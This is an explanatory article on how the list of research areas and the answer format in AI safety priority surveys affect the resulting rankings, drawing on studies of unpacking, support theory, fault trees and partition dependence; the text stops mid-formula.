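# How the list of research areas shown to experts shapes AI safety priority rankings

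## What a priority survey asks and where its list comes from

An AI safety priority survey is a questionnaire in which experts judge a list of research areas, risks or projects so that the organisers can rank them. AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers in the field pursue dozens of lines of work, and no funder can pay for all of them, so funders have reason to want a ranking by experts. But the ranking also depends on which areas the organisers put on the list, how broad they make each one and what they call it, so two teams that give different lists to the same experts may publish different priorities.

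O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) put one of the longest lists, with 105 areas of technical research, to 53 experts. They published the results in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Good overviews of the field already existed, but none ranked its parts, and O'Brien and colleagues feared that without a ranking, funders, policymakers and newcomers would follow the best-known laboratories and the prevailing approaches. They advise funders to spend modest sums over the next two years on independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and test environments in which many AI agents interact. On the survey's web page, IAPS also advises Congress and the National Science Foundation, a US government funder of research, to consider directly funding work in the most promising areas.

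Other teams have ranked related topics for similar readers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked projects for protecting AI systems from theft and attack. They wrote for policymakers, funders, researchers looking for open problems, and practitioners who want to enter the field. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks, hoping to help decision-makers allocate limited resources.

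The practice is older in medicine. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) describes the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative's procedure, which first appeared in 2007–2008. According to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*, governments, funders and multilateral organisations have led more than 200 published studies using it. *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health* applies the procedure in Afghanistan in the usual way. Experts propose research questions, then score them against fixed criteria, and the highest-scoring questions are meant to guide research and spending.

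### Importance and tractability

Organisers usually want to know how much good success in an area would do and how much progress extra effort would bring. O'Brien and colleagues called these importance and tractability. For importance, experts rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a statement that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated their agreement with a statement that about $10 million in additional funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

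O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages to get a promise score, with a maximum of 25. Work on forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, scoring 21.25 from an importance of 5.00 and a tractability of 4.25. Access control and interface hardening, a branch of security engineering, was rated nearly as important, at 4.75, but its tractability was only 2.75, so it scored about 13.1. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any definition affects the result, and that theirs puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage.

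An area's breadth also matters under these definitions. Solving all the core problems of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would presumably remove more risk than solving one part of it. An expert who reads the importance statement literally should therefore agree with it more readily when the area is broad. Narrow areas may score higher on tractability, since $10 million is a larger share of what they need. Respondents may not read the statements this literally, however.

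Gekker and colleagues used different measures. Fourteen workshop participants rated each project's importance on a five-point scale, and the team converted the five possible answers to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, to match the wording of the scoring guide. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched for existing work on it. The team combined the three in a measure of cost-effectiveness:

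cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI had the highest importance score, 46.89, but a cost-effectiveness score of 0.18. An open collection of security guidance scored 8.75 for importance but ranked first on cost-effectiveness, with 2.29. The way the list divides the field directly affects the cost-effectiveness scores. If three efforts already address a project, the team divides by four. If the list instead split that project into three narrower ones with one existing effort each, the team would divide by two, and each part would score twice as high as the whole did, provided the ratings of importance and effort stayed the same.

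### Drawing up the list

An item is one entry that respondents judge, such as a research area or a risk. A taxonomy is the scheme that divides a field into categories and items. O'Brien and colleagues used a two-level taxonomy. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20, then rated the items in those categories, which are called sub-areas in the survey.

O'Brien and colleagues included only technical work on or around the model itself. They left out governance, policy and the study of AI's social setting, which they consider a subject for future surveys. This kept the questions comparable, but the ranking doesn't show whether a dollar would do more in policy than in engineering. A survey with a different scope can make the same research look quite different. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a February 2026 poll about existential risk (human extinction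 or permanent loss of human power), listed 14 sub-fields, and respondents could pick up to three that deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% of the 58 people who answered chose "Technical AI safety research", which put it tenth, while advocacy and policy work came near the top. That single entry roughly covers all 105 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' list.

A taxonomy's granularity is how finely it divides a field or part of one. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is at the coarse end: it asked machine-learning researchers a single question about how much priority AI safety as a whole should have compared with its priority at the time. Granularity can also vary within one list. O'Brien and colleagues divided "Interpretability, explainability, and transparency" into seven items and "Cooperative AI and mechanism design" into three. Both counts were choices, and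 someone else could have divided interpretability into four items or fifteen.

Splitting means listing one area as several items, and lumping means listing several areas as one item. Saeri and colleagues used a heavily lumped list. They took their 24 risks from Slattery and colleagues, who found 1,725 documented risks in 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups. Lumping on this scale keeps a questionnaire short enough to answer but loses detail, because an expert who worries about only one risk in a group has to give the whole group a single score. Rudan describes a more disciplined approach in health research. The CHNRI method defines several levels of "depth" for research ideas, including avenues, options and questions, so that organisers can tell whether two entries are at the same level before anyone scores them.

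Items can also overlap. Saeri and colleagues list "Weapons & Cyberattacks" and "Dangerous capabilities" separately, but say that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. In the leaders' poll, one respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown or moratorium on AI development. Another thought the question of whether AI systems have feelings, which the organisers had listed separately, was part of a broader category about making the long-term future go well.

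Respondents may also understand the name of the field differently. *Expert Survey*, by O'Brien and colleagues, refers to "AI Reliability & Security" in the report, but its title on the site of the machine-learning conference ICML has "AI Safety & Security". The 2021 survey found that machine-learning researchers gave AI safety far more priority than a similar group had in 2016, but its authors caution that different definitions in the two surveys may explain some of the increase.

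No list of research areas is complete. O'Brien and colleagues invited respondents to name missing areas after each category and received 16 distinct suggestions, which have no scores because nobody else had the chance to rate them. An organiser can partly cover the gap with a catch-all item, such as "other", that stands for everything the list does not name. Unlike suggestions in a text box, a catch-all item gets a score or a share from respondents like any other entry.

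Most of these lists are based on earlier ones. O'Brien and colleagues started mainly from a 2024 overview by Anwar and colleagues of open problems in the safety of language models, then added, removed and reworded items after talking with about 15 experts. They acknowledge that this involved their own judgment and may have introduced selection bias. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda rather than a survey, draws on proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by an international group of experts, and from other frameworks for setting priorities. The organisers then revised the text over several rounds of comments from conference participants. Through this kind of reuse, later surveys can adopt a division that one author made for convenience, and it can look more settled each time.

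Gekker and colleagues relied more on conversation. They invited 30 people to interviews and conducted five, which led to a preliminary list of 60 projects. Workshop participants proposed more, the researchers removed duplicates, and the final list had 68. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The authors disclose that several recommended projects match the company's services. RAND, a research institute that took part in the study, had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured those projects. This is a reasonable safeguard, though reviewers can notice a biased recommendation more easily than a project that nobody thought to list.

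The taxonomy can also affect who answers. O'Brien and colleagues cited example papers for each area, recruited mainly by inviting those papers' first authors, and then added others. An area absent from the list had no example papers, so its specialists were less likely to be invited.

### Four ways of answering

The response format is the way in which experts give their judgments. Four are common.

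In a survey with separate ratings, respondents score each item on its own, so a high score for one item does not limit the score of another. The 2025 survey of 105 areas used this method.

A survey can ask respondents to divide a fixed total of points or probability, such as 100 points, among the options, so that giving more to one leaves less for the rest. Saeri and colleagues used a version of this within each risk, asking experts to divide probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

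In a ranking, respondents put the items in order. When the list is long, organisers often ask only for the top few, or for an unordered choice of up to three, as in the leaders' poll.

With paired choices, respondents see two items at a time and say which matters more, and the organisers rank the items from many such comparisons.

Different question formats can produce different rankings, even with the same panel. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, "Dangerous capabilities" tied with "Competitive dynamics" for the highest mean severity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news report on the study, gives the results when the same experts named their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while dangerous capabilities, at 21.6%, also fell behind power centralisation and disinformation. The question also changed from severity to concern,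 so the difference can't be attributed to the format alone.

### Changed judgments and changed counting

Suppose a survey lists interpretability as one item but splits evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, into five: tests for hacking skills, knowledge of biological weapons, deception, persuasion and the ability to do AI research. Every expert rates evaluations of any kind 4.5 out of 5, interpretability 4.4 and everything else below 4. The five kinds of evaluation take the top five places, and interpretability comes sixth. If the survey had listed evaluations as a single item, the same opinions would have put interpretability second. A funder who supports the top five areas would fund only evaluations under the long list, but would fund evaluations, interpretability and three other areas under the short one.

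The list can change a ranking without changing the experts' answers, because it affects how those answers are combined. *AI Security Priorities* reports a similar case. Its top ten projects by importance included one on government intelligence about threats (second, with 46.75) and one on better ways to share information across industry and government (seventh, with 37.89). After the scoring, the team merged these two with a third project from the cost-effectiveness list because they were thematically close. This moved a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, which scored 33.14, from eleventh to tenth in the published table, although no expert had rescored anything. The merger was reasonable, but readers who see only the published table can't separate the experts' judgments from the later editing.

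The list can also change the answers themselves. An expert who sees only the word "evaluations" may think of routine benchmark tests and give the item a 3. If the item instead describes tests for knowledge of biological weapons, she may think of a particular catastrophe and give it a 5, though she has learned nothing new. To correct for this change in judgment, an analyst would need to know how she would have answered with the other list.

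The two effects can occur together, and either could produce the same lopsided top ten, but testing for them requires different evidence. Anyone with the published scores can test for changed counting by merging or dividing items and recalculating the ranking, as long as the scores for the parts are a fair guide to a score for the whole. Recalculation cannot show how experts would have answered a different list, so to find out whether the list changed their judgments, a researcher has to randomly assign experts to different versions and compare their answers. This is known as a split-ballot experiment.

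## Unpacking: areas described in parts are judged weightier

Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of its parts. In psychology experiments, people usually judge an event more probable when its description is unpacked, even though both descriptions cover the same possibilities. Most of these experiments concern probability rather than research priorities, but if experts react to research areas in the same way, an area will score higher in a survey that lists its parts than in one that gives only its general name.

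### Support theory

The best-known account of unpacking is support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler presented in *Support Theory* (1994). They assumed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. A description calls some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is the description's support. When someone judges how likely it is that description A is true rather than description B, the theory predicts this answer:

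P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for A and for B. In ordinary probability theory, "death from a natural cause" and "death from cancer, a heart attack or another natural cause" must have the same probability, because they describe the same event. In support theory the longer description can have more support, because it mentions causes that a reader of the shorter one might not think of.

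One experiment asked about causes of death in the United States. Some participants judged the probability that a death was due to a natural cause, and their average answer was 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave cancer 18%, heart attacks 22% and other natural causes 33%. These add up to 73%, which is 15 points more than the first group's answer, although they cover the same deaths. Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity.

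People who estimate the probability of death from "natural causes" have to think of the causes themselves and may miss some. When they estimate the probability of death from cancer, they compare one definite cause with all other causes of death, a vague category that brings relatively little to mind. This makes their estimate for cancer too high. The same happens with heart attacks and with other natural causes, so the sum of the separate estimates is too high.

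Under the formula, an unpacked description gains only if its rivals stay general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "natural causes" has a support of 58 and "unnatural causes" a support of 42, which gives the 58% above. Naming cancer and heart attacks might raise the support for natural causes to 73, and the judgment to 73 ÷ (73 + 42), or 63%. If the question also names accidents, murder and suicide, and the support for unnatural causes rises from 42 to 60, the judgment falls to 73 ÷ (73 + 60), or 55%. A list that describes every entry in equal detail could therefore leave the comparison roughly unchanged.

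When only two descriptions compete, the answers share a denominator, so they must add up to 100%. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* cites supporting studies from several fields, in which people's probabilities for two exclusive events that covered all the possibilities added up to about 100%. Tversky and Koehler found subadditivity when there were more than two events. It was weaker when people estimated frequencies, such as the number of deaths in a group, than when they gave probabilities.

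### The fault-tree experiments

The experiments most similar to a priority survey predate support theory. They used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. Engineers use these trees to estimate how often complex systems will fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) varied a tree for the event "a car fails to start" and observed how people's estimates changed.

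The complete tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of students saw this tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. All of them had to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and divide them among the branches by cause. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

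If leaving out branches had not affected people's beliefs, the share given to "all other problems" would have grown by the missing branches' share. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results of this experiment and of a repeat with professional car mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches missing | "Other" with complete tree | "Other" expected with branches missing | "Other" actually given |
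|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The expected figures come from separate groups of 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the complete tree. In the first group of students, most of the missing branches' share went to the remaining branches. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%. A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a tree with missing branches thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

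Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures suggest a larger difference. With the same three branches missing, the students moved about 16% of the missing share to "other" and the mechanics about 41%. The groups of mechanics were small, so this comparison is rough, but it fits a later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*. In that experiment, people with more knowledge of the subject were more accurate and less biased than people with less knowledge, though they also did not adjust fully for missing categories.

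Requiring the answers to total 100 may have contributed, since people dividing a fixed total tend towards equal shares for the options they see. The experiment can't separate this tendency from forgetting. Either would make a published ranking depend on which areas the organisers listed separately.

### One longer description or several questions

An organiser can unpack a research area by naming its parts in the item's description, or by listing the parts as separate items and asking about each. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) calls the first method implicit unpacking and the second explicit unpacking. Their effects differ in size.

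Rottenstreich and Tversky studied the difference in 1997. In an example that *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) retells, people gave a higher probability to death from murder when the question mentioned murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance. In the original version of support theory, the support for such a description equals the combined support for its parts. Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this assumption, so that the support increases in steps:

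s(murder) ≤ s(murder by a stranger or an acquaintance) ≤ s(murder by a stranger) + s(murder by an acquaintance)

Their explanation for the right-hand step was that people who see both parts in one question start from their judgment of one part and adjust upwards too little for the other. People who answer a separate question about each part have no such starting point. Brenner and Koehler later tested a more general model in which every part makes its own contribution to the support for the whole.

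The car experiments fit this ordering. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to branches changed people's estimates only slightly, but showing one branch as two increased the share of failures people assigned to it. By analogy, listing seven kinds of interpretability research as separate survey entries would raise interpretability's perceived importance more than naming all seven in the description of a single entry.

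The same thing happens when the catch-all is divided. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants judged the probability of competing diagnoses in medical cases. Some saw a short list with diagnosis A, diagnosis B and a catch-all, and others saw a long list that divided the catch-all into named diagnoses. The probabilities added up to more than 100% with both lists, and the excess was greater with the long one. This pattern appeared on a numerical scale, a verbal scale and a scale that combined the two. The verbal scale is the most relevant to priority surveys, because many of them ask for degrees of agreement rather than percentages.

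### Parts that lower a judgment

Unpacking doesn't always raise a judgment. Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that the effect depends on which parts the description names. They asked people how probable it was that a death was due to disease. Naming typical diseases (heart disease, cancer and stroke) before "or any other disease" made little difference. Naming less typical ones, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, lowered people's estimates, even though the description still covered all diseases.

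Sloman and colleagues suggested that people interpret a general category through its typical members. Someone who reads "disease" already thinks of cancer and heart disease, so naming them adds nothing. Naming cirrhosis draws her attention to a rarer cause, and she doesn't fully correct for this when she reaches "any other disease". The result is hard to reconcile with the original support theory, which doesn't allow a longer description of the same event to have less support.

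Detail can also make an outcome seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor found this effect when people were told the routes to an outcome and the probability of each. For example, an outcome with a 25% chance may seem less likely to someone who reads that one route to it has a 10% chance and another a 15% chance. In six further experiments, *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* traced at least part of this to a small proportion of participants who gave very low answers. Some people didn't realise what the total probability was, and helping them understand the figures reduced the effect. A survey that describes an area as several modest contributions to safety could likewise lead a few respondents to underrate it.

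### Memory, attention and noise

Researchers disagree about why unpacking works, and the answer affects how much an expert panel should worry about it.

The most familiar explanation involves memory. People judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily, a habit known as the availability heuristic. Slovic and colleagues report that people in their studies thought homicides about as common as deaths from stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many people. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment in which participants estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "-ing", and how many had "n" as their sixth letter. They gave a higher number for "-ing", which cannot be right, because every such word also has "n" as its sixth letter. The more specific pattern made words easier to recall. Naming part of a research area could likewise remind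 an expert of work she had forgotten.

Tversky and Koehler also allowed for an effect of attention. An expert who knows all the parts of an area may still give a part more weight when she sees it named. Forgetting does not seem to be the whole explanation, because experienced mechanics should have been able to think of ignition faults themselves. They did better than the students but still gave "other" less than half of its proper share.

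Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three further explanations, specific to fault trees: that people can't recall the missing causes, that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important branches. They varied the credibility of the tree's source and found no effect. This is mild evidence against the idea that survey respondents mark down missing areas because they defer to the organisers' judgment.

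The noise explanation needs neither forgetting nor misplaced attention. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Costello and Watts argue that people reason according to probability theory but make random errors when they recall evidence. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* works through a related model. A person imagines N cases, counts how many fit the description, and then moves the answer slightly towards 50%, because a handful of imagined cases is weak evidence. If M parts make up a larger event, the sum of their judged probabilities exceeds the judgment of the whole by

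(M − 1) × α ÷ (N + 2α)

where α is the strength of the adjustment. With 11 imagined cases, an α of 1 and three parts, the excess is 2 ÷ 13, or about 15 points, which happens to equal the gap in the causes-of-death experiment. When the parts cover every possibility, the total exceeds 100% by (M − 2) × α ÷ (N + 2α). This is zero for two parts, so the model also reproduces the finding that two opposed probabilities add up correctly.

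Noise of this kind explains why the answers to several questions add up to more than the answer to one, because each answer has its own adjustment. In this simple form, it doesn't explain why people give a higher answer to a single question when its wording names the parts, or why untypical parts lower that answer. Those results suggest that memory and attention play a role. Other models, including the one in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, use mathematics from quantum theory and assume that thinking about one part changes a person's state of mind when they consider the next.

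These explanations could all be partly right. A survey organiser can reduce errors of memory by giving respondents better descriptions, but this won't remove an error that comes with every additional question.

### From probabilities to importance ratings

None of these experiments asked for the importance of a research area, so applying them to priority surveys requires several further assumptions.

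The safest explanation is that the wording of an area's description affects what an expert thinks about. To rate an area's importance, an expert has to think of ways it could prevent harm, much as someone judging the probability of death from disease has to think of diseases. Unpacking also affects judgments other than probabilities. In *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory*, people who estimated the length of a crime as a whole tended to underestimate it slightly, while those who had first broken it into parts tended to overestimate it.

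It is less clear that experts forget much. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey answered only about their own fields, and an interpretability specialist presumably needs fewer reminders about interpretability. The fault-tree results suggest that unpacking would still have some effect. The effect would probably be larger in a survey such as the 2026 poll of AI safety leaders, whose respondents judged the whole field.

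The weakest assumption is that a reminder always raises the rating. Adding a possibility can't reduce the true probability of an event, but an expert may rate an area by averaging its parts instead of adding up their benefits. If she thinks of one part worth 5 and then reads about another worth 3, she may settle on 4. In a similar mistake called the dilution effect, people sometimes become less confident in a conclusion when weak evidence for it is added to strong evidence. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* examines this effect in visual judgments. Feelings about the parts may matter too. *Giving more detailed information about health insurance encourages consumers to choose compromise* summarises research finding that unpacking a future activity can lengthen or shorten the time people expect to spend on it, depending on whether they find it pleasant.

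The arithmetic of subadditivity doesn't carry over to separate ratings. The causes of death exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to the probability of the whole, but two research areas can both be very important. If two parts of interpretability receive 4.5 and 4.4 on a five-point scale, their total of 8.9 has no meaning, and nobody can say whether it is too high. Even for probabilities, *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* disputes the usual inference that people's feelings of certainty add up to 100% when the two numbers they give do.

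O'Brien and colleagues' definition does imply a weaker rule, that a whole area should be at least as important as its most important part. If experts gave "interpretability" 4.0 and one kind of interpretability 4.6, their answers would break this rule, just as people break the rules of probability when they judge "A or B" less likely than B. Costello and Watts show that random variation alone can produce errors of this kind, so a few inconsistent answers from individual experts wouldn't show that the wording had an effect. A consistent difference between large groups would be better evidence. The rule doesn't apply to tractability, because a narrow part may well be more tractable than the whole.

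Surveys that ask experts to divide 100 points are closer to the original experiments because the shares have to add up, as they did for the students and mechanics. If an area is missing from the list, the points it would have received go to the listed areas.

In this example, an expert judges whether interpretability or security engineering is more likely to prevent the next serious AI accident. Security engineering has a support of 6 throughout. The table gives invented but plausible support values for interpretability under four descriptions, along with the rating she might give it each time on a five-point scale if she rated it alone.

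| Description of interpretability | Support | Judged probability that it, rather than security, prevents the accident | Importance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| General name only | 4 | 40% | 4 |
| Names typical parts, such as finding which concepts a model represents | 4 | 40% | 4 |
| Names a serious use she had forgotten, such as detecting hidden instructions that an attacker has planted in a model | 6 | 50% | 5 |
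| Names untypical parts, such as explaining refused loans to bank customers | 3 | 33% | 3 |

Listing typical parts doesn't change her judgment here because she was already thinking of them. Mentioning the forgotten use raises it, and listing untypical parts lowers it, although she could still count every other kind of interpretability research. The organiser could make the comparison fairer by also reminding her of forgotten uses of security engineering. If that raised support for security engineering from 6 to 9, the probability for interpretability would return to 6 ÷ (6 + 9), or 40%. Separate ratings aren't divided by a total in this way, so both areas might move up to 5, and the survey would no longer show that she preferred one to the other.

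## Partition dependence: shares drift towards equality across the listed items

A partition divides all the possibilities into options that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The possible answers to "On which day will it rain most?" can be divided into the seven days of the week, or into "a weekday" and "the weekend". Someone who knows nothing about the options has no reason to favour any of them, so she might give each the same probability, which is 1/7 in the first partition and 1/2 in the second. Psychologists call this starting assumption the ignorance prior. People who do know something about the options still tend to give answers too close to it, so their judgments change when someone divides the same possibilities differently, an effect called partition dependence.

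Partition dependence can occur even when experts already have all the relevant evidence in mind, whereas support theory relies on descriptions bringing evidence to mind. If a survey asks experts to divide 100 points among research areas, partition dependence moves each item's share towards 100 divided by the number of items listed. The total for an area listed as several items therefore moves towards several times that amount.

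### The hottest day of the week

Fox and Rottenstreich showed the effect in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) by changing only the wording of a question. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities (Sunday will be the hottest day or it won't) and an ignorance prior of 1/2. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and an ignorance prior of 1/7. Both questions have the same correct answer, but people gave higher probabilities in response to the first.

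Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, summarise the original results of these experiments before repeating the experiments themselves. Ninety-four people answered one version of the Sunday question and of two similar questions, about a university sports title and the day's best-performing stock. When the wording suggested many possibilities, 49% of the answers matched the corresponding ignorance prior exactly or almost exactly, compared with 19% for the other wording.

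To rule out the possibility that a phrase such as "the hottest day will be Sunday" simply sounds less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be a weekday. For this event, the longer partition gives the higher prior. Splitting the possibilities into weekday or not suggests 1/2, while counting each day separately suggests 5/7, or 71%. People gave an average of 61% with wording that suggested the two-way split and 72% with wording that suggested the seven-day split.

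The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. Seventy-three people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and judged how likely she was to receive an offer. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested that she either would or wouldn't, and 23% when it suggested that she was competing for one of a few places. In a last experiment, 144 people chose between a certain payment and a larger one that depended on a particular stock beating all the others. The gamble was chosen by 23% of people with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the other wording, a difference that was only just significant in a one-sided test.

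### Starting from equal shares

Surveys and risk assessments usually list the options and ask for a number beside each one. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied this practice among decision analysts, who often list mutually exclusive events that cover every possibility and ask a client or an expert for the probability of each. In five studies, the answers leaned towards equal probabilities for whatever events the list contained. This happened with separate events and also with continuous quantities, such as a price or a date, where the analyst has to choose how to divide the range into intervals.

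Their explanation is that a typical person starts by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjusts for what she believes, but doesn't adjust enough. A simple formula expresses this:

reported share = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × believed share

Here n is the number of items on the list, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards equality. When w is 0, people report exactly what they believe, and when w is 1, they give every item the same share.

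Suppose an expert thinks evaluations deserve 30% of a research budget, and her w is 0.4. If the survey lists five areas, an equal share is 20%, and she reports 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30%, or 26%. Now suppose the organisers split evaluations into four items and leave the other four areas whole. The list now has eight items, so an equal share is 12.5%. If she values the four kinds of evaluation equally, she believes each deserves 7.5%, and she reports 0.4 × 12.5% + 0.6 × 7.5%, or 9.5%, for each, which adds up to 38%. The split has moved 12 points of her reported budget from the other areas to evaluations, although her views haven't changed.

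For an area that appears as k of the n items, the formula becomes:

reported total share = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × believed share

Splitting an area changes only k/n, so the shift doesn't depend on how highly the expert rates the area. In the example, evaluations go from one item in five to four in eight. Their share of the list rises by 30 percentage points, and 0.4 of that is 12 points. An expert who thought evaluations deserved only 5% would also move by 12 points, from 11% to 23%, and would appear to have more than doubled her support. If the organisers instead split all five areas into four items each, evaluations would have four items out of 20 and would receive 26% again. Under this formula, a longer list therefore adds no distortion as long as it divides every area into the same number of items.

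Surveying more experts doesn't remove this bias. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large panel, but these experts all answer the same list, so their errors are biased in the same direction and remain in the average.

The formula is only an approximation, and the older fault-tree experiments, in which students and mechanics divided 100 car failures among listed causes, show one of its limits. The complete tree had seven entries, including a catch-all, "all other problems". The researchers then removed three branches, so that the catch-all covered those causes too and was one of four entries. People who ignored their beliefs entirely would have reduced the combined share of the catch-all and the three branches from 57% to 25%. This fall of 32 points is the largest that the formula allows if w is the same for both trees. The mechanics' figure fell by 23 points, which implies a w of about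 0.7. The figures for the two groups of students fell by 33 and 38 points, although the students gave the battery far more than an equal share and so weren't ignoring their beliefs. Something else must have added to the effect, and most likely the students also forgot some of what the catch-all covered.

Fox and Clemen reached the opposite conclusion about the same experiments, that easier recall of named events, doubt about what a category includes and a wish to please the researcher can't fully explain partition dependence. Both pieces of evidence are easiest to explain if forgetting and a pull towards equal shares both contribute.

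### A larger repeat of the 2003 experiments

Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 American adults recruited online. The original studies had 353 participants in total, all students. Ding and Feldman published their analysis plan in advance and randomly assigned each participant to one kind of wording for every question. The table gives the average answers and the value of w that each pair of averages implies, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the difference between the two ignorance priors. The last column applies that w to the example above.

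| Event | Average, yes-or-no wording (ignorance prior) | Average, many-options wording (ignorance prior) | Implied w | Points that evaluations would gain from the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 31.9% (50%) | 26.7% (14%) | 0.15 | 4 |
| One of seven teams wins the title | 27.7% (50%) | 25.1% (14%) | 0.08 | 2 |
| One of 30 stocks rises most | 19.8% (50%) | 18.0% (3%) | 0.04 | 1 |
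| Hottest day is a weekday | 56.8% (50%) | 66.9% (71%) | 0.47 | 14 |
| Applicant is offered a job | 59.9% (50%) | 47.5% (10%) | 0.31 | 9 |

All five pairs of averages differ in the direction that partition dependence predicts, but the gap for the stock is too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence for the sports title depends on the statistical test. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003. The choice between a certain $10 and a gamble on a stock did not show the predicted effect. With the yes-or-no wording, 21% took the gamble, compared with 24% with the other wording, a slight difference in the opposite direction. The 0.4 in the worked example is therefore towards the upper end of what this study supports, and for some questions the pull was close to zero.

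Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful" and say that partition dependence depends more on context than they had expected. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The disagreement is partly about how to count one study. Ding and Feldman had decided beforehand to declare success if at least three of the four studies held up. One study contained three questions, of which two held up, and their plan had no rule for this. After seeing the results, they counted it as a success, bringing the total to three. If they had counted it as a failure, the replication would have been mixed under their own rule.

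The values of w in the table may be too low for a survey that prints its options. A change of wording only affects people who adopt the partition it suggests, and many participants didn't. Among those who saw the yes-or-no version of the Sunday question, 34% answered within five points of 1/7, evidently because they had thought of the seven days themselves, and only 19% answered within five points of 1/2. Respondents who see eight research areas with a box beside each have much less freedom to imagine a different partition.

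But most of these questions concerned matters that participants knew almost nothing about, where one would expect the pull towards equal shares to be strongest. The results don't fit that pattern neatly, because the pull was weaker for the stock, about which participants could know next to nothing, than for the job applicant, whose letter they had read and whose chances they could roughly estimate from the company's plan to hire 10 of 100 applicants. The small group who answered the stock question first did show a gap, with averages of 22% and 14%, so answering several questions may make people less sensitive to the wording of the next. Ding and Feldman think any such order effect is probably very small.

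The gamble result bears most directly on funding decisions because participants had to choose instead of giving a number. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), a published assessment of the replication, is accompanied by comments from reviewers, one of whom thought this result pointed to a difference between choosing and judging. If so, a survey that asks for shares might be more vulnerable to partition dependence than one that asks which of two areas should receive the next grant.

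Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the effect. In two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009), the partition suggested by the question still influenced people who gave a lower and an upper probability. When that partition conflicted with the correct one, some people widened their range to include the answers implied by each. A wide range can therefore be a sign that a respondent has noticed more than one way to divide the possibilities, which a single number wouldn't show.

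### Whether expertise protects against it

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* contains a possible reason for expecting experts to do better. In its model, which also helped to explain unpacking, a person imagines a few cases and then moves her answer slightly towards a neutral value. If she is considering n options, that value is 1/n. The strength of the pull is then

w = αn ÷ (c + αn)

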